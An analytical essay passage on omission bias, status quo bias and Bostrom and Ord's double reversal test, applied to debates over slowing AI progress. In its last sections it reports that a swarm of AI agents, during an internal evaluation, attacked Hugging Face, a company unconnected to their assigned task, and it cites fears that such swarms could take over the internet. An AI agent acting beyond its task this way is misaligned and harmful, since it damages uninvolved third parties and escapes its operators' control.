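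Frank let a change happen, while Henry acted to prevent one. If change makes a bad result more painful, Frank should feel worse, but if action makes it more painful, Henry should. Ritov and Baron asked 20 students to rank the people in five such stories by how bad each person would feel. Fourteen students usually thought that the person who had acted to prevent a change would feel worse than the person who had let it happen, and four usually thought the opposite.

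In another experiment, Ritov and Baron studied choices instead of feelings. Fifty students adjusted pairs of student loans, library rules, bank accounts, restaurant vouchers and insurance policies until the two options in each pair seemed about equally good, and then chose between them. Ritov and Baron varied which option was the status quo and, separately, which option a student would get by doing nothing. When changing the option that required no action changed a student's choice, the student's choices favoured inaction 72% of the time on average. When changing the status quo changed a student's choice, the choices favoured the status quo 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

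In a further experiment with 25 students, Ritov and Baron tested the two biases against each other. They first recorded which option in each pair a student preferred. Later they described one of the two as the current arrangement and said that the other would replace it unless the student objected. When the current arrangement was the one they preferred, students let the other replace it 27% of the time. When it was the one they liked less, they objected in order to keep it only 10% of the time. Omission bias can explain the 27%, and status quo bias the 10%.

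These were small groups of students making imaginary decisions, and Ritov and Baron admit that people might become more attached to a status quo they had time to get used to. One of their results also suggests a separate status quo bias. In the experiment with 50 students, when both options required pressing a key and neither would happen by default, 62% of the changed choices favoured the status quo. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, later summarised this work as finding no preference for the status quo when both options required action. That summary does not account for the 62%, which was statistically significant.

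Baron and Ritov also report that Schweitzer (1994) found each bias without the other. His subjects favoured inaction when neither option was the status quo, and favoured the status quo when neither option was inaction. On this evidence, researchers who measure status quo bias are usually measuring a mixture of the two effects, and the pure preference for the present state appears only in some situations.

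Baron and Ritov's own results fit that description. In one experiment, 63 students rated decisions about pension funds and about trade policies that affected unemployment, on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated options that kept the interest rate or unemployment rate unchanged higher, by 8.4 points for pensions and 6.7 for unemployment, whether or not those options required action. But when 89 students had to choose whether a patient should stay on a cholesterol medicine or switch to another, they showed no significant preference for staying. When doing nothing meant staying on the old medicine, 44% of the students favoured inaction overall and 22% favoured action.

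In the experiment with the pension and unemployment questions, students could keep the outcome at its present value, but in the cholesterol experiment they could keep only the medicine, because the patient's cholesterol would change either way. People may care more about preserving a familiar result than a familiar way of producing it, though two experiments are too few to establish this.

Other evidence shows a preference for the present state that has little to do with inaction. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias*, asked people to rate policies and list their advantages and disadvantages. People found a policy more attractive when they thought it was already in force. They were only giving ratings, so they could not have been trying to avoid an act.

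In the question most relevant to the reversal test, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to set a quantity. The students acted as a water commissioner deciding how much water a town should get during a drought, and were told how much the previous commissioner had chosen in an earlier one. When the earlier amount was 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 200,000, they gave 183,000, and when it was 300,000, they gave 200,000. The facts about the town's needs were the same each time. The commissioner had to set an amount in any case, so a wish to do nothing does not easily explain the difference. Some students may have treated the earlier decision as useful evidence, but others were probably just influenced by the number.

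### How strong omission bias is

The most striking evidence of omission bias comes from imaginary decisions about vaccines. In a 1990 study by Ritov and Baron, people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could also kill the child. A parent who wants the child to live should accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people wanted a considerably lower risk. Those who were reluctant would accept about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk.

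In Baron and Ritov's later version with 41 students, about a fifth said they probably would not vaccinate even if the vaccine's risk was only 1 in 10,000. About a third said so at a risk of 5 in 10,000, and about half at 9 in 10,000. People were more willing to vaccinate if the deaths among vaccinated children would come from the vaccine failing to work rather than from the vaccine itself. The number of deaths was the same in both cases, but the parent's act would have caused them only in the second.

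Someone who accepts a vaccine risk of at most 5 to avoid a flu risk of 10 is giving harm from acting twice the weight of harm from not acting. The same weighting changes the earlier example of an irreversible project, where going ahead was worth 60 − 48 = 12. If the loss counts double because it would result from an act, going ahead is worth 60 − 96 = −36. A person who reasons like this will prefer to wait even if they will learn nothing and the choice will almost certainly lapse. They may say they are keeping their options open, but they are waiting because they give extra weight to harm from acting.

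Critics have questioned how far the vaccine results apply to other subjects. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) summarise Connolly and Reb's objections in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. Connolly and Reb argue that decisions about a child's life involve unusually rigid beliefs, and that researchers should simply ask people whether they would vaccinate instead of having them balance probabilities. Critics also suspected that the bias appeared mainly when the same person judged an act and an omission side by side.

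Jamison and colleagues addressed that last suspicion by showing each of 313 people only one ending of a story. In one story, a tennis player knows that his stronger opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. Across this story and one about a witness to a car accident, people rated the harmful act 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than the harmful omission, and the person who acted 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations more responsible.

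But they also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more and done more to cause it. So they may have condemned the act partly because it seemed to reveal a worse motive, and condemning an act for that reason is not a bias. They also expected slightly more regret after inaction than after action, the reverse of what Ritov and Baron's investment stories had suggested, so fear of regret is an unreliable general explanation for omission bias.

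The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If the judgements follow a bell curve, a typical person judging a harmful act is harsher than about two thirds of the people judging a harmful omission. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for this. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, so we should expect omission bias to influence how people judge a company or government more than what they would choose in its place.

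### Changing the default

Ritov and Baron's method also works outside the laboratory. To find out which bias affects a preference, we can change what happens if nobody acts, keep the possible outcomes the same, and see whether the preference changes.

Suppose a town is deciding whether its street lights should stay on all night or go off at midnight. Four groups of residents hear different accounts of what the lights do now and what they will do if the council takes no action. Changing the setting costs nothing. The percentages are invented:

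| What the lights do now | What they will do if the council does nothing | Residents who want them on all night |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | Stay on | 70% |
| Stay on | Go off at midnight | 40% |
| Go off at midnight | Stay on | 60% |
| Go off at midnight | Go off at midnight | 30% |

An ordinary study would compare only the top and bottom rows and find a difference of 40 percentage points, which it might attribute entirely to status quo bias. The middle rows show that the default accounts for 30 of those points and the present state for 10.

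We can ask a similar question of one person who opposes turning the lights off: what would they want if a new timer were about to turn the lights off at midnight unless the council pressed a button? If they would want the council to press it, they are not simply avoiding action. They may be attached to the present arrangement, or they may have a good reason to want light at night. If they would leave the timer alone, they have favored inaction in both cases. Someone who hears both questions can easily make their answers match to appear consistent, so researchers should put different versions to different people.

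People must also believe that the outcomes stay the same. Baron and Ritov varied the current number of flu deaths while keeping the number predicted for the coming year fixed, and people were more willing to vaccinate when the current number was higher. This looked like an effect of the status quo, but in a follow-up, several people explained that they had used the current deaths to judge how dangerous the flu would be, despite the prediction they had been given. Similarly, if the lights are due to go off at midnight, residents might assume that some expert recommended it, so it helps to say that the timer's setting is an accident.

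Ritov and Baron also suggest a remedy, requiring a decision either way. If the council has to press one button to keep the lights on and another to turn them off, it cannot choose by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron are less enthusiastic about sunset laws, which make a rule expire unless legislators renew it. These laws offset the existing rule's advantage but may go too far, because inaction then favours removing it.

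### Governments and laboratories

AI progress continues if a government does nothing, so omission bias favours allowing it, while attachment to the present *level* of capability favours a halt. Attachment to the present *pace* would also favour intervention if the pace is rising on its own, because keeping it constant would mean restraining companies.

If a laboratory builds a more capable system, any resulting harm comes from something the laboratory did, so omission bias favours not building it. Status quo bias also favours not building it, because it favours keeping the laboratory's models at their present capability.

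| Who decides | What happens if they do nothing | What omission bias favours | What attachment to the present level favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | Companies keep raising the level | Letting progress run | A halt |
| A laboratory | Its own models stay as they are | Not building | Not building |

An opinion about what governments should do is therefore more informative than an opinion about what laboratories should do. If someone says a laboratory should not train its next model, either bias could be responsible, or neither. If they also want the government to order a halt, omission bias is an unlikely explanation. If they instead want the government not to intervene, they may be objecting to action in both cases.

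What counts as inaction can change within a laboratory. Once engineers have started a training run that will finish by itself, stopping it requires action, so omission bias favours letting it finish. Managers can also choose the default, by ruling either that a run begins only if a safety committee approves it or that it begins unless the committee objects. The committee has the same evidence and the same two choices under either rule, but Ritov and Baron's results suggest that it would let more runs go ahead under the second. Requiring the committee to record a decision for or against each run would avoid favouring either side.

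The same problem affects a pause in development. If the pause ends on a fixed date unless governments extend it, development resumes when they do nothing. If it lasts until governments lift it, doing nothing keeps the pause in place. People who argue over how long a pause should be may care at least as much about which of these rules applies.

Omission bias may be weaker in governments than in private individuals. Ritov and Baron say that in their earlier work, people favoured action over inaction when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected. Yeung, Yay and Feldman, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an early summary of the meta-analysis, also suggest that the bias is weaker when the decision-maker has high responsibility for the potential victim. Citizens may hold a government responsible for protecting them, and blame it for a disaster it could have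 prevented. A minister who expects that blame would have less reason to prefer inaction. But the full meta-analysis included too few studies for a firm conclusion about the effect of responsibility.

None of these experiments asked about AI, so they do not test whether either bias explains what people think about its pace. The AP-NORC poll does not test this either. A person can think progress is too fast and still oppose every law that would slow it, because of omission bias or because they expect the laws to work badly.

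A survey could distinguish the two biases by varying the default. Suppose an index of AI capability now rises by 10 points a year, and the choice is between a gain of 10 points and a gain of 5 next year. The survey would tell half the participants that the gain will stay at 10 unless the government acts. It would tell the other half that a shortage of computer chips will cut the gain to 5 unless the government releases chips from a stockpile it has no other use for. If most people in both halves preferred 10, they would be favoring the present pace, either because it is the present pace or because they had some reason to think it best. If most preferred 10 in the first half and 5 in the second, they would be favoring inaction. A shortage works better here than a new law, because people might take a law as evidence that slower progress is wise.

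An outside event also changes the pace in the double reversal test, where omission bias can distort the answer in a similar way.

### Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

A person whose preference has followed inaction may reply that this is not a bias. Many people believe it is worse to do harm than to allow it. Most of us think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull one out, even if the stranger drowns in either case. If doing harm really is morally worse, a minister might rightly refuse to cause a small harm to prevent a somewhat larger one.

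Ritov and Baron call omission bias irrational because they assume that people's goals concern the outcomes of their decisions. Someone with a moral objection to doing harm does not share that assumption, and an experiment cannot prove them wrong. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) reply that philosophers who defend the distinction rely in the end on an intuition that certain acts are worse than certain omissions. They add that the acts and omissions in the examples behind this intuition often differ in other ways. We may refuse to shoot one political prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten others, but giving in would also encourage more threats, which would be a reason to refuse even if doing and allowing harm were morally equal.

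This weakens the intuition, but not every example has such an explanation. Most people think a surgeon should not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even if nobody would ever find out. Believing in the distinction is reasonable enough that we should not treat everyone who does as biased.

The distinction is most plausible when an act would sacrifice one person to benefit others. In the imaginary vaccine case, the child who bears the vaccine's risk is also the one it protects. If the flu carries a 10 in 10,000 risk of death and the vaccine a 5 in 10,000 risk, vaccination halves that child's chance of dying. Parents who refuse for fear of harming the child expose the child to more danger, so the moral reply is much less convincing here.

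Decisions about AI are usually less clear. If a laboratory builds a system that harms people who never agreed to the risk, it has done something to them, and the benefits may go to others. The distinction can therefore support a laboratory's decision not to build. A government that slows progress may delay a medicine, and a patient dying for lack of it might say the government had done the harm by getting in the way. But the government could reply that it stopped companies from endangering other people, just as it uses speed limits to stop drivers from doing so. So the distinction is not a clear reason for governments to leave AI companies alone.

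It also doesn't support today's pace as such. If the shortage of chips were about to slow progress and intervening might harm someone, the same minister would have a moral reason not to intervene. Anyone who wants the government to keep the pace at 10 points under both defaults needs another argument.

The moral reply also changes the person's claim. The reversal test concerns judgements about overall consequences, and saying that it would be wrong to cause a harm doesn't imply that acting would have worse consequences. Someone can accept that acting would leave more choices open and still refuse to act. They should then give the moral objection as their reason and explain how much greater the harm from not acting would have to be before they thought it right to intervene.

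## Running the double reversal test

Many people answer the simple reversal test by pointing to the cost or danger of making a change. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test largely to address this objection. In this test, we imagine that people have already made the change for some other reason, and ask whether they should go back.

### The poisoned water

In Bostrom and Ord's story, a dangerous chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. It will cause mild brain damage that makes everyone slightly less intelligent. Scientists have developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it, and if they do, their intelligence stays where it was.

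Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water, and people's brains will gradually recover. Because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than anyone was before the poisoning. To stay at the old level, they would have to pour poison into the water or have surgery to dull their minds, which would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise at this point, it would also have been good to give people the therapy if the water had always been clean, because the result would have been the same.

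Their general procedure has four steps:

1. Start with someone who thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both have bad overall consequences.
2. Imagine that an outside factor is about to push the quantity in one direction, and ask whether we should offset it.
3. If so, imagine that the factor is about to vanish, and ask whether we should undo the offset.
4. If not, there is a strong *prima facie* case, meaning one that stands until somebody answers it, for making the same intervention today without any outside factor.

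The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present value of intelligence and the default outcome. People take the therapy to preserve the present value, but they accept the default when they leave the water clean, and the value rises. Someone who really thought the old level was best would want to restore it, so a person who refuses to do so has reason to doubt their original objection to enhancement.

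### How far the story covers costs and risks

Bostrom and Ord claim that the answer to the final question already takes account of the usual replies to the simple test. Cleverer children will need new school curricula whether a therapy or the end of a poisoning made them cleverer, so anyone who would still leave the water clean has decided that the benefit is worth the trouble. Someone who was frightened enough of what a more intelligent society might do would bring back the poison. If evolution had made the old level best for us, we should want to return to it. The people who become more intelligent in the story already exist, so even those who care only about existing people have to count the benefit.

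Bostrom and Ord consider two ways the story might still differ from enhancing healthy people today. First, people who had lived with the therapy for years might feel more comfortable with it, but Bostrom and Ord think this effect would be far too small to settle the question. Second, enhancing healthy people might set a precedent that leads to further enhancement, while treating the victims of a poisoning might not. They reply that a critic would have to show both that further enhancement is much more likely after enhancing healthy people and that it would be bad.

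Bostrom and Ord then repeat the story. One poison after another gets into the water, and each time people take a therapy to make up for the damage and later recover. At the end, average intelligence is much higher than it is today. They ask whether there was any round in which people should have left the damage untreated or kept the poison in the water.

A critic who thinks that a modest rise in intelligence would be good and an enormous one bad might allow five rises and stop the sixth, which would show that they think the best level is above today's. But if they can't name a round at which to stop, that is only weak evidence that the final level is a good one, because each round changes so little that it never seems worth stopping.

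The claim about costs is only partly right. Let *A* be the advantage of the higher level, *T* the cost of adapting to it, *I* the cost of the intervention and *R* the cost of undoing it. Making the change today is worth *A* − *T* − *I*. When the outside factor vanishes, people have already borne *I*, so leaving the offset in place is worth *A* − *T* and undoing it is worth −*R*. Suppose *A* is 10, *T* is 4, *I* is 8 and *R* is 3. Leaving the offset in place is then worth 6 and undoing it is worth −3, so people should leave it in place, even though making the change today would be worth −2.

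In the water story, *I* is small because the therapy is affordable, but *R* is large because returning to the old level would take poison or brain surgery. A person might refuse these even if the old level had been slightly better. We can avoid this problem by imagining a harmless, free pill that reverses the therapy. Most people would presumably refuse the pill too, so the argument about intelligence still holds, but for other quantities *R* could decide the answer.

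Christian Weidemann made a related criticism in 2009. He accepted that the double test is sometimes useful, but thought it could confuse matters, because the practical moral question about many enhancements may be how the transition costs compare with the benefits. A story in which somebody has already borne part of those costs is little help in answering that question. The story also leaves out the danger Clarke stressed, that an attempt to change a quantity may backfire, because everyone knows the therapy worked by the time the poison vanishes.

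### Height, life span and inequality

The double test can also support the status quo, as Bostrom and Ord show with their example of making everyone four inches taller. Suppose something is about to reduce average height, and growth hormone would safely and easily prevent this. People might have reason to take it, since so much is built for their present height. If the cause of the decline later disappeared, they might also have reason to stop taking the hormone, or to avoid growing taller in some other way. They would then have favored the same height throughout, for a reason that anyone can check. Bostrom and Ord add that the example is unrealistic. People are growing taller because they eat better, and the inconvenience could hardly justify the medical risks and costs of preventing this.

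Bostrom and Ord do not discuss one difference between the height example and the story of the water. The gene therapy in the water story is permanent, so people who do nothing more become cleverer. A hormone presumably works only while people keep taking it, so people who do nothing more return to their old height. To compare the two cases fairly, we should suppose that the growth treatment is permanent too, and that only a second treatment could prevent the extra four inches. Many people would probably then put up with being taller.

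Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to healthy lifespan. If an environmental factor threatened to shorten it, slowing ageing to compensate would seem a good idea. But when the factor disappeared, hardly anyone would recommend heavy smoking to keep lifespan at its old length. In another version, the poison threatens only the people who could afford an enhancement. Few would want those people to inject themselves with a neurotoxin after the poison wore off, even though this would stop them from gaining an advantage over everyone else.

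Other writers have made little use of the double test. Clarke remarked in 2016 that no philosopher seemed to have applied it in a published article or book, and no application seems to have become well known since. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) discusses seven biases that may affect opinions about enhancement, but recommends only the simple test. One reason may be that the double test needs an unusual chain of events to be invented for each new subject.

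### A chip shortage and its mirror image

We can invent the events fairly easily for the pace of AI progress. Suppose again that an index of AI capability is rising by 10 points a year, and that someone thinks a yearly gain of either 9 or 11 points would be worse. A shortage of computer chips is about to reduce the gain to 9. The government can bring it back to 10 by paying for extra computing from a fund it cannot spend on anything else. When the shortage ends, the gain will rise to 11 unless the government cuts the funding. Should the government cut it?

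The restriction on the fund matters because a person might cut ordinary research funding to save money, rather than because they thought 11 points a year was too fast. Similarly, after an epidemic, a government may close the extra hospital wards it opened simply because they are expensive to run, and we couldn't infer from this whether it wanted people to live longer.

In the reverse case, a foreign subsidy is about to make chips unusually cheap and raise the gain to 11. The government keeps the gain at 10 by applying a brake, such as a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. When the subsidy ends, the gain will fall to 9 unless the government releases the brake. Should it do so?

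Some people will reject the offset at the start. If they would welcome the slowdown that the shortage brings, they think a slower pace is better after all, and if they would welcome the cheap chips, they prefer a faster one. Someone who accepts both offsets can then give four combinations of answers:

| After the shortage | After the subsidy | Resulting yearly gains | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
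| Keep the funding | Release the brake | 11 and 10 | Faster is better |
| Cut the funding | Keep the brake | 10 and 9 | Slower is better |
| Cut the funding | Release the brake | 10 and 10 | The present pace is best |
| Keep the funding | Keep the brake | 11 and 9 | It is better to leave policies alone |

A person who keeps the funding and releases the brake has chosen the higher gain each time. In the second case they had to act to get it, so a dislike of acting cannot explain both answers. They should now reconsider their original claim that a faster pace would be worse than the present one. The same applies, in the other direction, to someone who cuts the funding and keeps the brake. That person may well have been worried about losing options all along, without noticing that this was a reason to go slower than today.

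Cutting the funding and releasing the brake is the only combination that fits the original claim that 10 is better than both 9 and 11. These answers resemble the ones about height. But someone strongly attached to the present pace would give them too, so the person still needs a reason for preferring 10, such as the forester's sawmill. For height, the reason is that doors and clothes already fit. It is harder to name anything that fits a gain of 10 points a year but not 9 or 11.

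It would be unfair to run only one of the two versions, because an advocate could choose the one that suits their side. The shortage can produce an argument for faster progress or for the present pace, but never for slower progress, and the subsidy can never produce an argument for faster progress. *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* argues that status quo bias may do less to hold back new technologies than ethicists have claimed, and weighs it against an opposite bias in favour of progress. Someone with a progress bias would have no trouble with the chip shortage, but might struggle to explain why, in the subsidy version, a brake that was acceptable last year must be removed.

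A mirror image of Bostrom and Ord's story, which they did not run, would have helped their argument. Suppose a harmless mineral in the water was about to make everyone cleverer, and people took a permanent drug to cancel its effect. Later the mineral runs out, and everyone will become less intelligent than before unless they take an antidote. Nearly everybody would take it. People would therefore end up with the higher intelligence in both stories, by refusing to act in the original and by acting in the mirror image. Together, the two stories are much better evidence that people value intelligence than the original is alone.

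### Leaving the offset alone in both versions

For the last combination in the table, following the procedure for each version separately would give us a strong case for speeding AI progress up (from keeping the funding) and a strong case for slowing it down (from keeping the brake). Both cases could be right only if the present pace of 10 points a year were worse than both 9 and 11, which is possible but unlikely.

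More likely, the person prefers to leave things alone. In both versions they choose the result that follows from doing nothing, and the pace makes no difference to their answers. Ritov and Baron's students, who often favoured whichever option required no action, might well have answered like this. Caviola and colleagues treat omission bias and status quo bias as separate sources of people's dislike of enhancement. In the story of the water, attachment to the present level favours restoring the poison, while omission bias favours leaving the water clean. Bostrom and Ord therefore weaken the influence of status quo bias by setting up a choice in which omission bias supports their conclusion.

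A preference for leaving things alone can also be sensible. Suppose that gains of 9 and 11 are each 1 unit worse than a gain of 10, and that changing any government programme does 3 units of harm through lawsuits and confusion. The government should then keep the funding in one version and the brake in the other, even though 10 is the best pace. To set this harm aside, we can ask what the government should do if Nebel's genie would change the programme without it.

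If the person still wants to keep both policies, we can require a decision either way, as Ritov and Baron recommend. Suppose the funding and the brake both expire on the day the outside factor vanishes, and a minister has to sign an order renewing or ending each one. Someone who now renews the funding and ends the brake prefers a faster pace, which the earlier answers didn't show. Someone who renews both may just dislike reversing a decision, which is another kind of attachment to what exists. In either case, supporters of faster or slower progress can't quote only the answer that favors their side.

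### Routes that end in different places

The argument also depends on the claim that both routes lead to equivalent results. Bostrom and Ord say it is very hard to find a difference in expected consequences that could plausibly be decisive. They may be right about a therapy that everyone knows to be safe. But in their scenario many years pass between the poisoning and the recovery, and in real life people would learn a great deal about a therapy in that time.

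Suppose, with invented figures, that higher intelligence is worth 1 unit, that untreated brain damage would be a loss of 3, and that the therapy has a 10% chance of causing a hidden harm of 20, which is an expected harm of 2. In a world with clean water, the therapy is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so people should refuse it. In the poisoned world, it also prevents the loss of 3, which outweighs the expected harm, so they should take it. Suppose also that the harm, if it was coming, had an 80% chance of appearing before the poison vanished, and that it has not appeared. The chance that it is still to come is then about 2.2%. Even if reversing the therapy would remove that danger, keeping the therapy would be better by about 0.57 units.

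These people gave the answers that Bostrom and Ord expect, yet they were right to reject the therapy when the water was clean. They later accepted its risk because the alternative was worse, and by the end they knew more about that risk. The double test therefore takes account of the risk that remains at the end of the story, which may be much smaller than the risk people would face today.

This is a serious problem for using the test against an option-preservation argument, since such arguments usually depend on learning. Someone might oppose faster AI progress today because nobody knows whether safety testing can keep up with it. If the chip shortage lasted three years and researchers found a way for testing to keep up in that time, the same person could then support keeping the extra funding. That wouldn't show that the government should have provided it three years earlier.

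Choices can also be lost during the interval. While the brake was on, researchers might have moved to a country that had none, so releasing it would no longer bring the pace back to 10. Or the companies that received the extra funding might have driven their competitors out of business, so cutting the funding would do far more damage than never having started it.

The test is also harder to apply to the pace of AI progress than to intelligence, because AI capability keeps rising while the funding offsets the shortage. Average intelligence stays the same while the therapy offsets the poison. If the AI index starts at 100, it will be at 130 after three years. The final question is then whether to speed up progress from 130, but the original proposal was to speed it up from 100. A person might reasonably think that systems at 100 are harmless enough for faster progress but systems at 130 are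 not, or that faster progress would be more acceptable at 130 because society will have learned to cope by then.

Nordmann's short comment on the double test points towards the same weakness. He admits that his charge of a false dichotomy does not straightforwardly apply to it, but he thinks it shows even more clearly that Bostrom and Ord do not understand people who see human beings as creatures of history. This objection is too sweeping, because a history that makes no difference to anybody's life or values is a poor reason to reject the comparison. It is more convincing when we can say what happened along the way. A society that has survived a poisoning together may have different institutions and fears from one that chose enhancement in comfort, and Bostrom and Ord pass over this quickly when they use the word "equivalent".

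We can reduce the problem by supposing that the chip shortage lasts one month, the index hardly moves, no company closes and nobody learns anything about safety. The two routes then lead to nearly the same situation. Someone who opposes faster progress because they are waiting to learn something should want to cut the funding at the end of the month, since they still haven't learned it. If they would keep the funding, and would release the brake in an equally short version of the mirror image, the hope of learning does not explain their opposition to a faster pace. If they would keep the funding only after a long shortage, we can ask what they expect people to have learned by then, and whether anyone is trying to learn it now.

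## Applying the steps to the claim that slower AI progress keeps options open

Supporters of slower AI progress often give option value as their reason. In one online discussion, a supporter argued that taking more time before training the most powerful systems would make us less likely to get stuck with a poor outcome, because AI will very likely change the world irreversibly and we are still learning about it. This person thought that raising the chance of an excellent future by 2% mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner.

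Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses in AI development, replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, though large changes tend to be harder to reverse than small ones. He thought the argument amounted to a general rule of delaying large changes to preserve option value. He asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution. Following such a rule in the past would have delayed a great deal of social, material and moral progress.

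His opponent answered that people at that time could not have used the information a delay would have given them, whereas researchers can study AI now. The opponent added that even if industrialisation went well overall, this doesn't show that caution would have been the wrong attitude beforehand.

The point about hindsight is fair, but it doesn't show that caution would have been right either. The point about learning is more useful because it replaces a rule about large changes with a rule about changes we can expect to understand better by waiting. A parliament that banned steam engines for twenty years would have learned almost nothing about coal's effect on the climate, which scientists worked out much later, in societies that industry had made richer. But injuries to children in cotton mills were visible within a few years, and a slower spread of mills might have given lawmakers time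 to respond. So the value of delay depends on which harm we have in mind, even for the industrial revolution.

We can also reverse Barnett's question. If it would have been bad for the industrial revolution to come twenty years later, would it have been good for it to come twenty years sooner? Someone who says yes is consistent in preferring faster progress. Someone who thinks either change would have been bad is claiming that the revolution happened to come at the best time, and should give a reason.

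Whether a 2-point higher chance of an excellent future is worth a ten-year delay also depends on how long that future would last. Suppose the delay raises the chance from 50% to 52%, any other outcome is worth nothing, and the excellent future would end on the same date either way. The delay is then worthwhile only if that future would last more than 260 years without the delay. Someone who discounts later benefits at 3% a year should reject the delay however long the future lasts, since waiting ten years reduces its value by about a quarter. Two people could therefore agree about AI and still disagree about the delay because they value the distant future differently.

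### Building a brake and using it

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the most advanced AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that preparing to slow AI down is different from calling for a slowdown now, and the signatories asked only for the preparation.

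This is an option in the economists' sense, like the traveller's refundable ticket. People give something up now for a choice they may never use, so they can support the request without thinking the present pace is too fast. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

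Like any option, this one can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a slowdown will become necessary, that the governance tools would then work 60% of the time, and that a successful slowdown would be worth 50. The tools are then worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6. If they cost 1 to build, and there is a 10% chance that governments misuse them, causing a loss of 20, the net value is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. If the chance of misuse is 30% instead, the net value is −1. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI expressed a worry about misuse when he signed the statement but hoped the tools would not become sprawling or excessive.

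The quantity at issue in the statement is governments' ability to slow AI development. The signatories want to increase it, so they pass the simple reversal test. Their opponents may escape the test too, because if governments have almost no such ability, it can hardly go lower, just as the number of smallpox cases can't fall below zero. But the signatories mention existing work to monitor new models, so we can ask an opponent whether governments should abandon that work. An opponent who would keep it and add nothing has to explain why the present amount is right.

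People who signed the statement still have to defend their view of the present pace. A signatory who thinks that both faster and slower progress would be bad now might say that today's pace keeps our options open. But the signatories say that the option to slow down does not exist yet. If AI systems start to automate AI research before anyone has built the tools for slowing down, it may be too late to use them. A person who values that option has some reason to want slower progress until the tools are ready, or at least to want the tools built quickly.

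### How much slower

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that companies must slow down now, for two reasons. The first is that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which speeds up progress. The second is that in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company unconnected to the task they had been given.

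Amodei wants AI to progress more slowly than it does today, so he is not defending the status quo. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own development. His preferred pace is therefore between zero and today's, and he should be able to say roughly where.

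The clearest clue is his hope for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. How large a slowdown this requires depends on how close those levels are. If the pace is constant and models would reach a critical level in *n* years, delaying that by *m* years means cutting the pace to *n*/(*n* + *m*) of its present value:

| Time to the critical level at the present pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
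|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% of the present pace | 20% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 2 years | 67% | 50% |
| 4 years | 80% | 67% |

Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. If this is the critical level he has in mind, which he doesn't say, an extra year or two would mean cutting the pace to between a half and a fifth of today's. He also assures readers that progress will still seem fast, which may lead them to imagine a much smaller cut, so two people who both support "an extra year or two" could want very different policies.

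We can also ask why Amodei wants one or two extra years and not three. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he thinks companies could do with the time: run their operations better, align models with human values, study what happens inside them, and test them for longer. These are good uses, but they don't show that a third year would do more harm than good. Amodei may not need a precise answer, since delays close to the best length are often about equally good, but he does need some idea of when further delay would stop being worthwhile.

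He is more specific about learning. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying the dangers with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". So he could consistently oppose a slowdown in 2023 and support one in 2026, and other people can check his reason.

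But a critic could use the same reasoning to put off the slowdown again. If researchers learn more from more capable models, they should learn even more from next year's. To resist this, Amodei has to argue that the extra knowledge is no longer worth the extra danger. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for this, because he thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage. Whether the danger began to outweigh the knowledge in 2026, or will a year or two later, is still a matter of judgement.

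People who agree that AI should slow down may also have different things in mind, such as the pace of research or the pace of public release. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him as saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would give schools and employers more time to adapt, but it would do much less about the danger that worries Amodei, because models can do harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved had not been released.

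### Slowing alone and slowing together

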